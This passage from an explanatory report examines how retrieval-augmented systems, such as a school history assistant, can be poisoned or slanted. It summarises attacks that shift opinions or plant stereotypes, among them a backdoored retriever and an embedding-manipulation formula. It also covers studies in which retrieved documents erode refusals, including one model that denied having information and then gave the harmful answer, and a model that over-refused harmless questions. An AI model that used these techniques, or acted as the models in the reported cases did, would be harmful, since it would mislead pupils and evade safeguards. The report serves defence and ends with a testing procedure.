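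With Qwen2.5 as the generator and Contriever as the retriever, Gong and colleagues report a score of 0.49, whichever side they promoted. The score would be about this high if half the answers moved one step, such as from neutral to supporting, or if a quarter moved all the way from one side to the other. But the clean system scored 0.24 when they reran it, because its answers vary. Subtracting this leaves 0.25 (they report 0.26 in the text), or about an eighth of the scale. This figure is still approximate, because some answers may have moved away from the side the attacker wanted.

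The *FlippedRAG* results are easier to interpret.

| Retriever | Wanted side | Topics that moved towards it | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Support | 53% | 0.67 |
| Contriever | Opposition | 53% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Support | 30% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Opposition | 40% | 0.33 |

These figures are for Llama 3 8B. Across the models they tested, Chen and colleagues found an average shift of about 0.46. Their abstract describes a 50% shift in opinion, which seems too strong, since 0.46 is 23% of the distance from opposing to supporting. When they ran the clean system twice, the average shift was between −0.03 and 0.07. This is consistent with the 0.24 that Gong and colleagues found, because random movements in opposite directions cancel out in Chen's measure but add up in Gong's.

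The newer retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, roughly halved the shift. The generators in both studies are small and now old, so current systems may respond differently. *FlippedRAG* also gives two success rates, 53% and 63%, for what appears to be the same set-up (support with Contriever), a difference of three topics out of 30.

#### One question or a whole topic

Both teams adapted PoisonedRAG to push an opinion. In the single-question test, it shifted opinion slightly more than FlippedRAG, by 0.76 towards support and 0.83 towards opposition. In the whole-topic test with Qwen2.5, its shift was only 0.09 to 0.10 above the clean system's normal variation, compared with 0.25 for Topic-FlipRAG. This weaker result would be expected, because each PoisonedRAG passage starts with a copy of one question. A worksheet that covers many points from one side may therefore influence more of a term's questions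 than a passage built around a single question.

The studies disagree about which subjects are most at risk. Chen and colleagues found education topics among the easiest to shift, but Gong and colleagues found them the hardest. Neither result is a good reason for a school to assume that its subject is safe.

#### Effects on readers' opinions

Each team also tested its attack on 54 people. Half used the clean system and half used the poisoned one, and then everyone gave an opinion. Chen and colleagues used a scale from 1 (opposed) to 7 (in favour), while Gong and colleagues converted their scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

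| Study | Topic | Promoted side | Clean group | Poisoned group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Genetically modified organisms | Support | 4.88 | 5.55 |
| Chen and colleagues | Corporate income tax | Opposition | 3.59 | 2.70 |
| Chen and colleagues | Medical aid in dying | Opposition | 4.70 | 2.66 |
| Gong and colleagues | Becoming vegetarian | Support | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Gong and colleagues | Colonising space | Opposition | 0.76 | 0.59 |

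All five differences go in the direction the attackers wanted, and the three that Chen and colleagues found are statistically significant. Both teams compared opinions after the session, so existing differences between groups of 27 could explain part of the gap. The studies also cannot show whether the effect lasted. Still, participants' views moved after they read answers from a system that mostly selected among published arguments. *Topic-FlipRAG* tested college students, and younger pupils may well know less about a topic before they ask.

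### Bias about groups of people

An attacker can also slant how a system describes people of a certain age, race or sex. Wang and colleagues designed an attack called BRRA to strengthen stereotypes about these groups. A program writes passages and rates them on whether they look credible, whether they seem authoritative, and how strongly they push a model towards the stereotype. It then uses the best ones to improve the next batch. The apparent authority comes partly from invented studies and institutions, so BRRA uses false statements as well as slant.

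The attack also changes the stored embeddings. If *h*ₚ is the embedding of a planted passage and *h*_q that of the question, the attacker replaces *h*ₚ with

$$h'_p=h_p+\lambda\,\frac{h_p\cdot h_q}{\lVert h_q\rVert^{2}}\,h_q$$

The added term is the part of the passage's embedding that points towards the question, multiplied by λ. A larger λ turns the embedding further towards the question and raises the passage's score. The attacker also puts planted passages first in the index, so that they rank higher when scores tie, and changes the prompt so that the model treats them as fact. Someone who can only upload a worksheet couldn't make any of these changes.

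Wang and colleagues tested four models on fill-in-the-blank items about older people and Asian people. Each item offered a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated option. The table shows how often the models chose the stereotype.

| Model | Age, clean | Age, poisoned | Race, clean | Race, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 70% | 35% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 60% | 35% | 50% |
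| Qwen-2.5-32B | 5% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 90% | 30% | 55% |

The increases for age are large, and all four models moved in the same direction on both subjects. But every figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each may be based on as few as 20 items. If so, the 15-point increases for race would amount to three items each. Choosing between three options is also quite unlike writing a paragraph for a pupil.

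BRRA also has a feedback loop. When the system gives a biased answer, the attacker turns it into a new passage and adds it to the knowledge source, where later answers can draw on it. The attacker gives more weight to passages based on more strongly biased answers. The figures above compare a clean source with a poisoned one, so they do not show how much the loop contributes. A school could accidentally create a similar loop if teachers uploaded the assistant's answers as worksheets.

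Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *Your RAG is Unfair*, put the bias in the retriever with an attack called BiasRAG. According to the survey *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2024), the attack first trains the component that embeds questions so that it associates certain groups with biased ideas, and then adds matching material to the knowledge source. Tran and colleagues explain that the training pulls questions containing a trigger towards the chosen group and towards concepts connected with the bias. Bagwe and colleagues report that the attack has high success rates, while passages stay relevant and the system remains useful for ordinary work.

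Checking passages for relevance is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of attack. A passage about crime in an immigrant neighbourhood may be accurate and relevant to a question about that neighbourhood. The results are biased if the system retrieves it every time, ahead of passages on work, schools and family life. An operator would have to compare results across many questions and groups to see this bias.

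### Polluted evidence in long answers

In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers such as biographies and explanations. They collected clean web passages for 766 questions and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them to include at least one checkable error while staying on topic and sounding plausible. The rewrites had to keep 50–80% of the original words and a neutral, encyclopedic tone.

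They used four types of pollution in roughly equal numbers. The last column applies each to the Maji Maji War.

| Type | What the rewriting does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Changes one clear fact | The war begins in 1907 |
| Conflicting | Reverses a claim or contradicts a key detail | German troops left the crops alone |
| Misleading | Keeps some true statements but omits or stresses others so that the reader draws a wrong conclusion | Deaths in battle appear as the total for the war |
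| Fabricated | Adds plausible details that do not exist | A commission that never met clears the army |

The model then read 20 passages for each question, of which none, half or all were polluted. To score an answer, a program split it into factual claims and checked each one against web search results. The score, out of 100, combines the share of claims that were supported with whether the answer contained enough supported claims. The table gives averages over four sets of questions for ordinary RAG, without the defence that the paper proposes.

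| Model | No retrieval | Clean passages | Half polluted | All polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 | 54.4 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6 | 70.6 | 41.7 | 25.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 | 82.2 | 45.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 72.1 | 46.6 | 30.9 |

Clean retrieval helped every model. With half the passages polluted, every model did worse than it had with no passages, even though it still had ten clean ones. Longer answers probably have more places where errors can enter, since the model takes many details from many passages and another passage may not cover the same detail.

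Scores fell most on biographies. GPT-5-mini's score dropped from 83.2 with clean passages to 15.2 with only polluted ones. Biographies consist largely of names, dates and places, which are easy to change without making a sentence sound odd. The smallest drop for any model and question set was from 79.6 to 52.9.

These results are only indirect evidence about slant. The averages combine all four types, so they don't isolate the harm done by the misleading passages. Even the misleading passages had to contain a factual error, unlike the five passages on the Maji Maji War, which contained none.

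The scoring would also miss a one-sided but accurate answer, because it checks whether the claims in an answer are true and whether there are enough of them, but not whether they cover both sides. The second answer about the war could score as well as the first. An operator who relies on this kind of factual score needs a separate test for omission.

### Slant that nobody planted

Attackers exploit weaknesses that ordinary sources and retrievers already have. *No Free Lunch* (2024) found that RAG could make a model's answers less fair even with clean datasets. Censoring only some of the biased material about a category did not prevent fairness from declining for that category. A school that removes offensive passages from its assistant's sources therefore can't assume that the assistant will treat groups fairly.

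Web pages also mislead without an attacker's help, because people arguing online quote selectively, repeat rumours and leave out inconvenient facts. Eletter and colleagues based their pollution types partly on Zeng, Gupta and others' fact-checking dataset of misleading search results, which they cite as evidence that models rely too much on retrieved text and repeat plausible misinformation. The history assistant's selected pages might include a campaign group's account of a massacre, or a regiment's account of the same day, and both could be honest but leave out what the other side remembers.

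The retriever also introduces bias. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested systems with small language models by changing demographic details in the input. The changes led to fairness violations in retrieval in 28.5% of cases, and in the final output in up to 33%. The paper concludes that the bias starts with retrieval, contrary to the common assumption that it arises mainly when the model writes the answer. *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* is less definite, saying that unfairness may arise at either stage.

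The retriever should find different passages if one pupil asks how the war affected women and another asks how it affected men. Different passages are harder to justify when all that changes is that a pupil mentions their own background. A school could test for this by asking the same question with and without such a remark, then comparing the passages as well as the answers.

Wang and colleagues cite research in which a fairer ranking reduced bias in the retrieved passages and sometimes also improved the model's answers. Such an improvement seems plausible for history, where one side's passages often contain facts that the other side left out.

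### Slant and legitimate interpretation

Many historians would say that every answer has some slant, because every account selects. A historian who puts forced cotton-growing at the centre of the Maji Maji War is explaining the war, which is part of a historian's work. A list of events with no emphasis would teach a pupil very little. On this view, the first answer in the example is a reasonable interpretation, and adding passages on forced labour to a source that lacked them would improve it, even though the stance of the answers would shift.

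Equal numbers of passages are not a neutral standard either. As part of a proposed defence, Wang and colleagues measure the balance of the retrieved passages as

$$\text{balance}=\frac{n_s-n_a}{n_s+n_a}$$

where *n*ₛ counts descriptions that fit a stereotype and *n*ₐ counts descriptions that contradict it. Two of each give 0, the ideal score, whatever the quality of the evidence. The same problem affects the stance scale, on which 1 means neutral. One topic in *FlippedRAG* was whether schools should use corporal punishment. The clean system strongly opposed it, and the attack reversed that position. If the evidence is mostly against corporal punishment, a neutral answer would also have misled the reader. A stance shift shows that something changed, but not that the original answer was fair.

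Others would say that selection becomes manipulation when readers can't see it and would have reached a different conclusion if they could. A historian signs the book, states the argument and expects other historians to reply, whereas the assistant gives the pupil a few paragraphs with no named author. The pupil doesn't know that two headings led the assistant to leave out the forced labour and the famine. On this view, it matters little that the teacher who wrote the headings meant no harm.

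This second view is more useful for someone who runs a system, because intent is hard to establish, but the operator can check whether the answer left out anything in the knowledge source that would substantially change the lesson. The second answer about the Maji Maji War clearly fails this test, because it gives no reason for the revolt and omits the famine that caused most of the deaths. The first answer has a smaller gap, since a pupil who asked what happened should also hear about the missionaries and the Africans who fought for the Germans.

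When a point remains in dispute, it helps to attribute each view to the people who held it. An answer can say that German officials described the war as a rebellion and that Tanzanian nationalists later saw it as an early struggle for independence. The pupil then knows that these are interpretations and whose they are. Attribution works less well when one side left few written records, as is common in colonial history, because the retriever has few accounts from that side to find.

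People will still disagree about which omissions matter, and a technical test can't settle that. In a school, the decision usually falls to teachers, exam boards and sometimes a ministry. A ministry that approved only textbooks with the second account of the war would control the selection more completely than most attackers could. The school would not discover this by searching for planted passages or comparing the assistant's answers with the approved sources.

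## Harmful and culturally offensive text presented as teaching

Pupils are poorly equipped to notice a false or slanted answer because they are still learning the subject. They also give the assistant some of the authority of the teachers who told them to use it. And because a whole class tends to ask about the same topic in the same week, one bad passage may reach most of the pupils.

All three claims are plausible, but there seems to be no published experiment in which real learners used a poisoned RAG tutor. *FlippedRAG* and *Topic-FlipRAG* showed people answers from poisoned systems but measured opinions rather than learning. The rest of the evidence comes from tutors that gave wrong answers for other reasons, so applying it to planted text is an inference.

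### When a tutor is wrong

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, came closest. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic. Their 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site that resembled an online course and used the chatbot as they liked. They could check its replies in an online textbook or with a search engine. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it.

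Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors answered 25–30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60–66% of the same problems for a group that encountered none.

Some participants checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already believed, which doesn't work if they know nothing about the subject or are mistaken about it. Others were new to the topic and assumed that the chatbot knew better. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Scores fell furthest among women and people with little prior knowledge. A poisoned tutor would therefore probably be most harmful to the pupils in greatest need of tutoring.

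The size of the effect may be different in a school. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and it included no children. Some participants may have noticed an error without pressing the button, although the drop in scores suggests that most did not. The errors were directly relevant to the practice problems, whereas a planted passage may concern something no test covers.

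Two studies of maths tutoring are more reassuring. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners working on 12 problems to get feedback that was correct, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to get no feedback. Learners given correct feedback and those given always-wrong feedback both improved significantly, and both gained more than those given none. The always-wrong group was also more confused and took longer. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) found that people learned more from AI explanations with wrong arithmetic and wrong final answers than from seeing only the correct answer, though less than from correct explanations.

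These results probably don't apply to a poisoned history source. A learner can check a sum by redoing it, but can't work out the number of evictions in a village that way. Feedback that is always wrong is also easier to distrust than a poisoned source whose answers are mostly correct. The group whose feedback was half wrong is a better comparison, and Steinbach and colleagues do not report a significant gain for it.

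Learners do not always follow a chatbot's advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined how students used ChatGPT on quiz problems. In 46 cases (14.6%), they ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong. When ChatGPT's advice was both incorrect and irrelevant, students followed it to a wrong answer 13 times and ignored it to reach a right answer 9 times. The paper concludes that these students did not rely on ChatGPT too much.

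A good AI tutor may also make very few errors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. A model drafted 3,617 messages about maths, and a human tutor checked each one before the pupil saw it. A later review found five factual errors, about 0.1% of the messages, and nothing harmful. Pupils whose tutors used the model did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone.

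But the software gave the model the question, the pupil's wrong answer and a prepared explanation of the mistake, and nobody had tampered with any of it. A model that follows good material this closely might do the same with a planted passage. The review also covered only the messages that tutors had edited or rewritten, so it would have missed errors in any message that a tutor approved unchanged.

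Having a teacher check the assistant's answers should help, but the teacher will sometimes agree with a false answer because the assistant gave it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring with suggestions from an AI system. When they saw only the AI's label and that label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%, significantly more often than people who saw no suggestions.

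### A teacher's authority

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 tutor in a university database course in Canada. There, 199 students answered a hard question alone and could then revise their answers with the tutor's help. The tutor often explained the question badly, and the average score fell by 0.10 out of 1. Yet students' confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

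For half the students, the tutor added a reminder to check its reply. Their scores still fell, by 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the others, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). Li, Song and colleagues (2026) followed up the statistics study in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. They found that a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning.

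At the start, the database students rated their trust in chatbots' answers at only 3.15 out of 7. But many said they trusted this chatbot because their instructor had approved it, and one would not have trusted it without the professor's guarantee. A school gives its assistant the same kind of backing. If a teacher tells the class that the assistant uses the school's textbooks, pupils may also trust a comment that the loader picked up from a web page.

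Knowing that the tutor is a machine may not make pupils more careful. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) found little evidence that computer science students' ratings of how helpful or reliable feedback was depended on whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. The study could not rule out that this belief affects how students react once they notice a mistake.

Younger pupils may be more easily impressed by a confident tone. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build chatbots and choose how certain they should sound, on a scale from 1 to 3. The average choice was 2.68 among elementary school pupils, 2.62 among middle school pupils and 2.29 among high school students. Some middle school pupils built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose, and one called such a chatbot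 trustworthy because it did what it was meant to do. The study did not test whether children believe false answers, and each age group had a different kind of workshop.

Asking pupils whether they like the assistant will not reveal the problem. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), undergraduates who accepted more of a chatbot's errors also tended to trust it more afterwards (*r* = 0.441) and to be more satisfied with it (*r* = 0.348). In *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 empirical studies, Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) list over-reliance and weaker independent learning among the risks. They argue that students who see a model as an authority may skip the reasoning and questioning that learning requires.

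### One passage and a whole class

A mistake in a textbook or by a teacher also reaches a whole class, but everyone can open the textbook to the same page. A retrieval-augmented system answers each pupil privately and in slightly different words, so the teacher may only find out about a mistake when the same odd claim appears in several essays.

A rough estimate can show how far one passage might spread. Suppose that someone plants a false story about a village during the Great Famine. The number of answers that mislead a pupil and go unreported is

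$$E=N\times r\times a\times u,\qquad a=g\times \ell$$

where *N* is the number of questions on the topic, *r* is the chance that the search retrieves the passage, *a* is the chance of adoption and *u* is the chance that nobody reports the answer. Adoption has two parts: the model has to repeat the claim (*g*) and the pupil has to accept it (*ℓ*). All the values below are assumptions.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis for the middle value |
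|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, *N* | 240 | 240 | 240 | 120 pupils who ask two questions each |
| Retrieval, *r* | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | A guess, since it depends on the competing passages |
| Model repeats the claim, *g* | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | A guess for a claim that no other passage contradicts |
| Pupil accepts it, *ℓ* | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 13 of the 22 cases in the ChatGPT field study |
| Nobody reports it, *u* | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | The 15% reporting rate in the statistics study |
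| **Misleading answers, *E*** | **4** | **49** | **183** | |

The range is too wide for a forecast, but a school can replace the guesses with its own measurements. The middle value of *u* is probably too low, because a pupil who has accepted a claim has little reason to report it. If none of these pupils reported anything, the middle estimate would rise from 49 to 58.

The formula also counts each report as correcting only one answer. In the middle case, the false story appears in 96 answers. If each had an independent 15% chance of prompting a report, the first report would come after about seven answers on average, and a school that removed the passage at once could prevent most of the rest. At 1%, which may be more realistic for obscure local history, there is a 38% chance that nobody would report any of them. Pupils in one class also share gaps in their knowledge, so their chances of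 reporting the story are not really independent.

### Harm and offence

Text is harmful if it could leave a pupil or somebody else worse off, for example by encouraging self-harm, describing a dangerous experiment as safe or exposing private information. Text is culturally offensive if members of a community would reasonably see it as demeaning, trivialising or misrepresenting their people, history or practices. Some text is both, such as a passage that justifies violence against an ethnic group. A wrong safety instruction in chemistry is only harmful, and a crude caricature of a religious festival may be only offensive.

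Offensive text can hurt a pupil who does not believe it. If the planted passage insults the villagers, the estimate therefore no longer depends on whether the pupil accepts it, and the middle case rises from 49 unreported answers to 82. A false claim can also offend one pupil and mislead another in the same class.

In *EduZone*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of using language models in schools into six categories with 28 subcategories. The last column gives examples for the history assistant.

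| Category | Some of its subcategories | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Self-harm, substance use, graphic content | A detailed description of starvation in an answer for an eight-year-old |
| Bias and hate speech | Ethnicity, religion, class | A passage that defends evictions by calling the tenants inferior |
| Privacy and data misuse | Disclosure of personal data, copyright violation | A teacher's upload that contains pupils' names and marks |
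| Misinformation | Factual inaccuracy, misleading framing, fabricated content | A relief committee that never existed |
| Excessive cognitive load | None | Several pages of unexplained statistics |
| Academic misconduct | Cheating, exam leaks | The answers to next week's test |

In a test of ten models, another model played pupils and teachers who hid a harmful purpose behind an ordinary request. The tested models complied in 40.5% of cases on average, ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 63.1% for Qwen3-8B. Single requests succeeded 29.9% of the time, while conversations that adapted to the model's replies succeeded 53.6% of the time. The tests used harmful requests and no planted documents, so these rates do not measure how often a harmful retrieved passage would appear in a model's answer.

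Misinformation seems harder to stop than open prejudice. In a sample of 260 scenarios, the models complied with 46.4% of attempts to get misinformation and 28.1% of attempts to get biased content. The best general safety filter cut the rate for bias to 0.9% but the rate for misinformation only to 27.8%.

The categories also miss a good deal of offensive teaching material, because *EduZone* defines bias as content that promotes or justifies discrimination, harassment or violence.

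### Offence depends on the community

For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools in Hawai'i, where the state requires schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. They showed the educators material that ChatGPT and Gemini had generated, including a maths puzzle in which children pick pineapples on a farm outside Honolulu.

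Most participants found the puzzle offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai'i, although it contains no slur and doesn't promote discrimination. They would have preferred a crop from their pupils' own lives, such as taro. But some participants in one workshop saw no bias in the puzzle, even though they taught on the same island as the others. An operator who had asked only those participants would have kept it.

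The educators described five kinds of cultural misrepresentation:

- **Errors.** ChatGPT mixed up two traditional stories about Māui that pupils had to learn.
- **Superficial detail.** Pictures of Hawai'i kept including people in hula skirts.
- **Western narratives.** One educator said that accounts of the islands' history gave the US government's side and left out Queen Lili'uokalani's.
- **Lack of diversity.** A generated picture of a classroom showed only Polynesian children, although many pupils at the school were white or from other backgrounds.
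- **Culture as something past.** A traditional fishing method that people still practise first appeared as an old-fashioned line drawing.

Someone from elsewhere might miss most of these. The researchers showed a generated picture that misrepresented a bamboo stamp used to decorate cloth, and participants in one workshop had never heard of the object. A Native Hawaiian participant in another workshop thought many newly arrived teachers would use the picture without questioning it.

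Even a source in the community's own language can offend. Participants had read Hawaiian-language newspapers that called surfing bad, because the editorial line depended on who was in charge. Before trusting a source, some wanted to know who wrote it and who had taught the author, since two versions of a story may both be legitimate. Zhao and colleagues also warn against treating the erasure of Hawaiian history as just another perspective. When one view denies that something happened, it is not enough to attribute each view to the people who held it, as a history assistant might do for a disputed war.

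The study was small and did not involve RAG or an attacker. Its examples may not apply elsewhere, but an operator in Ireland or Tanzania can expect the same kinds of disagreement. Someone who wanted to cause offence could also exploit these disagreements by planting text that seems harmless to the staff member who checks it.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

Removing every bad document would not make the answers safe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. The share of unsafe answers changed markedly for eight models, mostly rising. The table gives this share for five of the models.

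| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Unsafe documents did more damage, but they were rare. In 94.7% of cases, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate was therefore

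$$0.947\times 7.9\%+0.053\times 31.5\%\approx 7.5\%+1.7\%=9.2\%$$

and more than four fifths of its unsafe answers came from safe documents.

An and colleagues found two explanations in a sample of these answers. Sometimes a model put harmless information to harmful use, such as by turning a text about police tracking devices into advice on avoiding the police. In other cases, it added harmful details from its own training, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that a model treats the task as summarising sources, which differs from the situations in which its developers trained it to refuse. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more documents tended to make it worse.

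In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, then put 346 of them to five small open models under four conditions: no documents, a set of documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful information correctly.

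| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

An ordinary encyclopedia article that happened to contain the answer was by far the most dangerous kind of document. Documents on the same topic that lacked the answer mostly made little difference to the rate of harmful answers or reduced it. When automatic judges rated the answers for harm, only Qwen gave more harmful answers with these documents than with none. In one case, it said the documents did not contain the information and then gave a harmful answer anyway.

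Both studies found that retrieval can weaken a model's safeguards, but their findings differ on how often safe documents are the cause. They used different models and questions, and An and colleagues relied on two models to classify documents as safe or unsafe. Some of the documents classified as safe may have contained more of the answer than those two models detected. The models tested in both studies are old or small, and the 2026 study tested no commercial models because its questions would have broken the providers' rules.

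Ministral and Qwen became noticeably more likely to give harmful answers about suicide and self-harm when the documents contained the harmful information. A school's ordinary reference books may therefore need attention even if nobody has altered them, because a minority of pupils will ask the assistant for dangerous information.

How a model refuses also matters. Without documents, Phi-4 refused one violent question because it could not promote harm, and suggested where to find support. With unrelated documents, it replied only that they did not cover the subject. Both answers count as safe, but the second would not help a pupil in distress.

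### When a passage loses its frame

History lessons often use offensive sources on purpose. During the Great Famine, some British newspapers blamed the character of the Irish poor. A textbook might reprint one of these articles and explain who wrote it, what it left out and how such views affected relief. An answer can teach about the article in the same way by saying who made the claim and how it compares with the evidence, instead of stating as fact that the famine was so severe because the poor were lazy.

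Splitting a document into passages can separate an article from the explanation that frames it. OpenAI's default settings, described earlier, start a new passage every 400 tokens. If the only explanation comes before the article and the article is at least 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) long, at least one passage will start inside the article and contain part of it without the explanation. Adding a second explanation after the article would help, because a passage would then miss both only if it fell entirely within the article, which is impossible if the article is shorter than 800 tokens.

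The retriever may even rank the passage without the frame above the textbook's commentary. If a pupil asks why so many people died, the newspaper gives a direct answer, while the commentary discusses the newspaper. Adding the chapter title to each passage helps only if the title contains the warning, as "Victorian prejudice against the Irish" does and "Attitudes to the poor" does not.

A model can also ignore a document's teaching purpose when the document is complete. In one case that An and colleagues describe, the document explained why people deny climate change and how to counter their arguments, but the model used it to write a speech in favour of denial. The user had asked for something harmful, so the case doesn't show how often an ordinary homework question would have the same result.

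Some teaching tools are designed to present a historical figure's views without commentary. Zhao and colleagues showed educators a conversation between a pupil and a simulated Captain James Cook, who described his voyages to Hawai'i as feats of navigation and left out the colonisation. The real Cook might well have spoken that way, but no historian is there to tell the pupil that Cook's crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians.

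An attacker could delete one sentence of explanation from a selected web page and leave the historical quotation alone. The quotation would still match the original in the archive, so a teacher who compared the two would find nothing wrong.

### What heavy filtering removes

If a school avoided these problems by removing everything that might upset or offend, it would also remove much of the history. A filter against graphic content could block descriptions of starvation, and one against ethnic insults could block both the newspaper article and the memoir of someone who heard those insults. Pupils would then learn that there was a famine, but not how people suffered or how others excused it.

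Leaving things out can also cause offence. Some of the strongest complaints in the Hawai'i workshops were about missing history, and one participant said that AI had denied events that the educators knew had happened. Removing passages is also likely to affect some accounts more than others. A source may contain many passages from the official account of a colonial war but only two from the people who lost it, so removing those two would leave out the losing side entirely.

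Automatic filters differ in what they would remove. On average, the three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* flagged 15.5%, 16.5% and 25.0% of the answers to questions about hate speech. Indira Saravanan and Fraser thought the judges had missed some harmful answers. Many of these described historical events, and a history teacher might reasonably want to keep some of them.

Frequent refusals can also make a system look safe while making it less useful. Gemma 7B's low rate of unsafe answers in the study by An and colleagues came partly from its difficulty in using documents. It refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions, while no other model refused more than 4.7%, and it answered only 42.5% correctly. In the *EduZone* tests, by contrast, GPT-5.6-Luna had the lowest rate of risky answers, and it offered a safe alternative more often than it refused outright. Gemma 4 12B refused more often and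 still gave more risky answers.

Strict filtering is easier to defend for some material, such as instructions for self-harm, which have no educational value that would justify keeping them. Filtering by age is also easier to defend, since an eight-year-old does not need the same account of a massacre as a sixteen-year-old. Offensive historical sources need a person's judgement, preferably from someone who knows both the subject and the community, but people may disagree about who that should be. When the Hawai'i educators discussed who should oversee such decisions, one workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third was interested in leaving it to each school.

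## Testing a system for poisoned and slanted sources

An operator can measure how vulnerable a system is by adding test passages to a private copy and comparing its answers before and after. The earlier answers are needed as a baseline because a RAG system also makes errors, refuses questions and varies its answers without an attack.

### The procedure

1. Copy the whole system, including the index, retriever, reranker, prompt and model version, to a place that pupils can't reach. Turn off email and other tools, and any memory that carries over between sessions. Delete the copy after the test, since a forgotten test passage would be real pollution.

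2. Choose questions from real use, after removing anything that identifies a pupil. Add questions about each person, place and event in the syllabus, and set some questions aside that no test passage will target. Include different wordings. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o reword each question ten times, then used five versions to prepare attacks and the other five to test them.

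3. Decide what the imagined attacker can do before seeing any results. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell effects apart when the passage's content, the attacker's knowledge of the question, the number of passages and the range of questions they target all change at once. A school could start with one worksheet by someone who has read the syllabus but not the pupils' questions, and then vary one thing at a time.

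4. Put every question to the clean copy at least twice, and save the retrieved passages along with the answers. Drop any target question to which the clean system already gives the false answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, chose their questions this way.

5. Add the test passages by the route the attacker would use, so that the loader converts and splits them as usual. Choose false claims that would do little harm if they leaked, and include an invented name that is easy to search for. Test slant separately, with passages that are accurate but one-sided. In another run, add an accurate, balanced passage of similar length and wording, to see how much of the change comes merely from pushing out another passage.

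6. Ask the same questions again with nothing else changed.

7. Compare the answers question by question. If a defence stops ten false answers but causes eight new ones, the total falls by only two and hides most of what happened. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) notes that recent benchmarks report attack success and usefulness only as overall rates.

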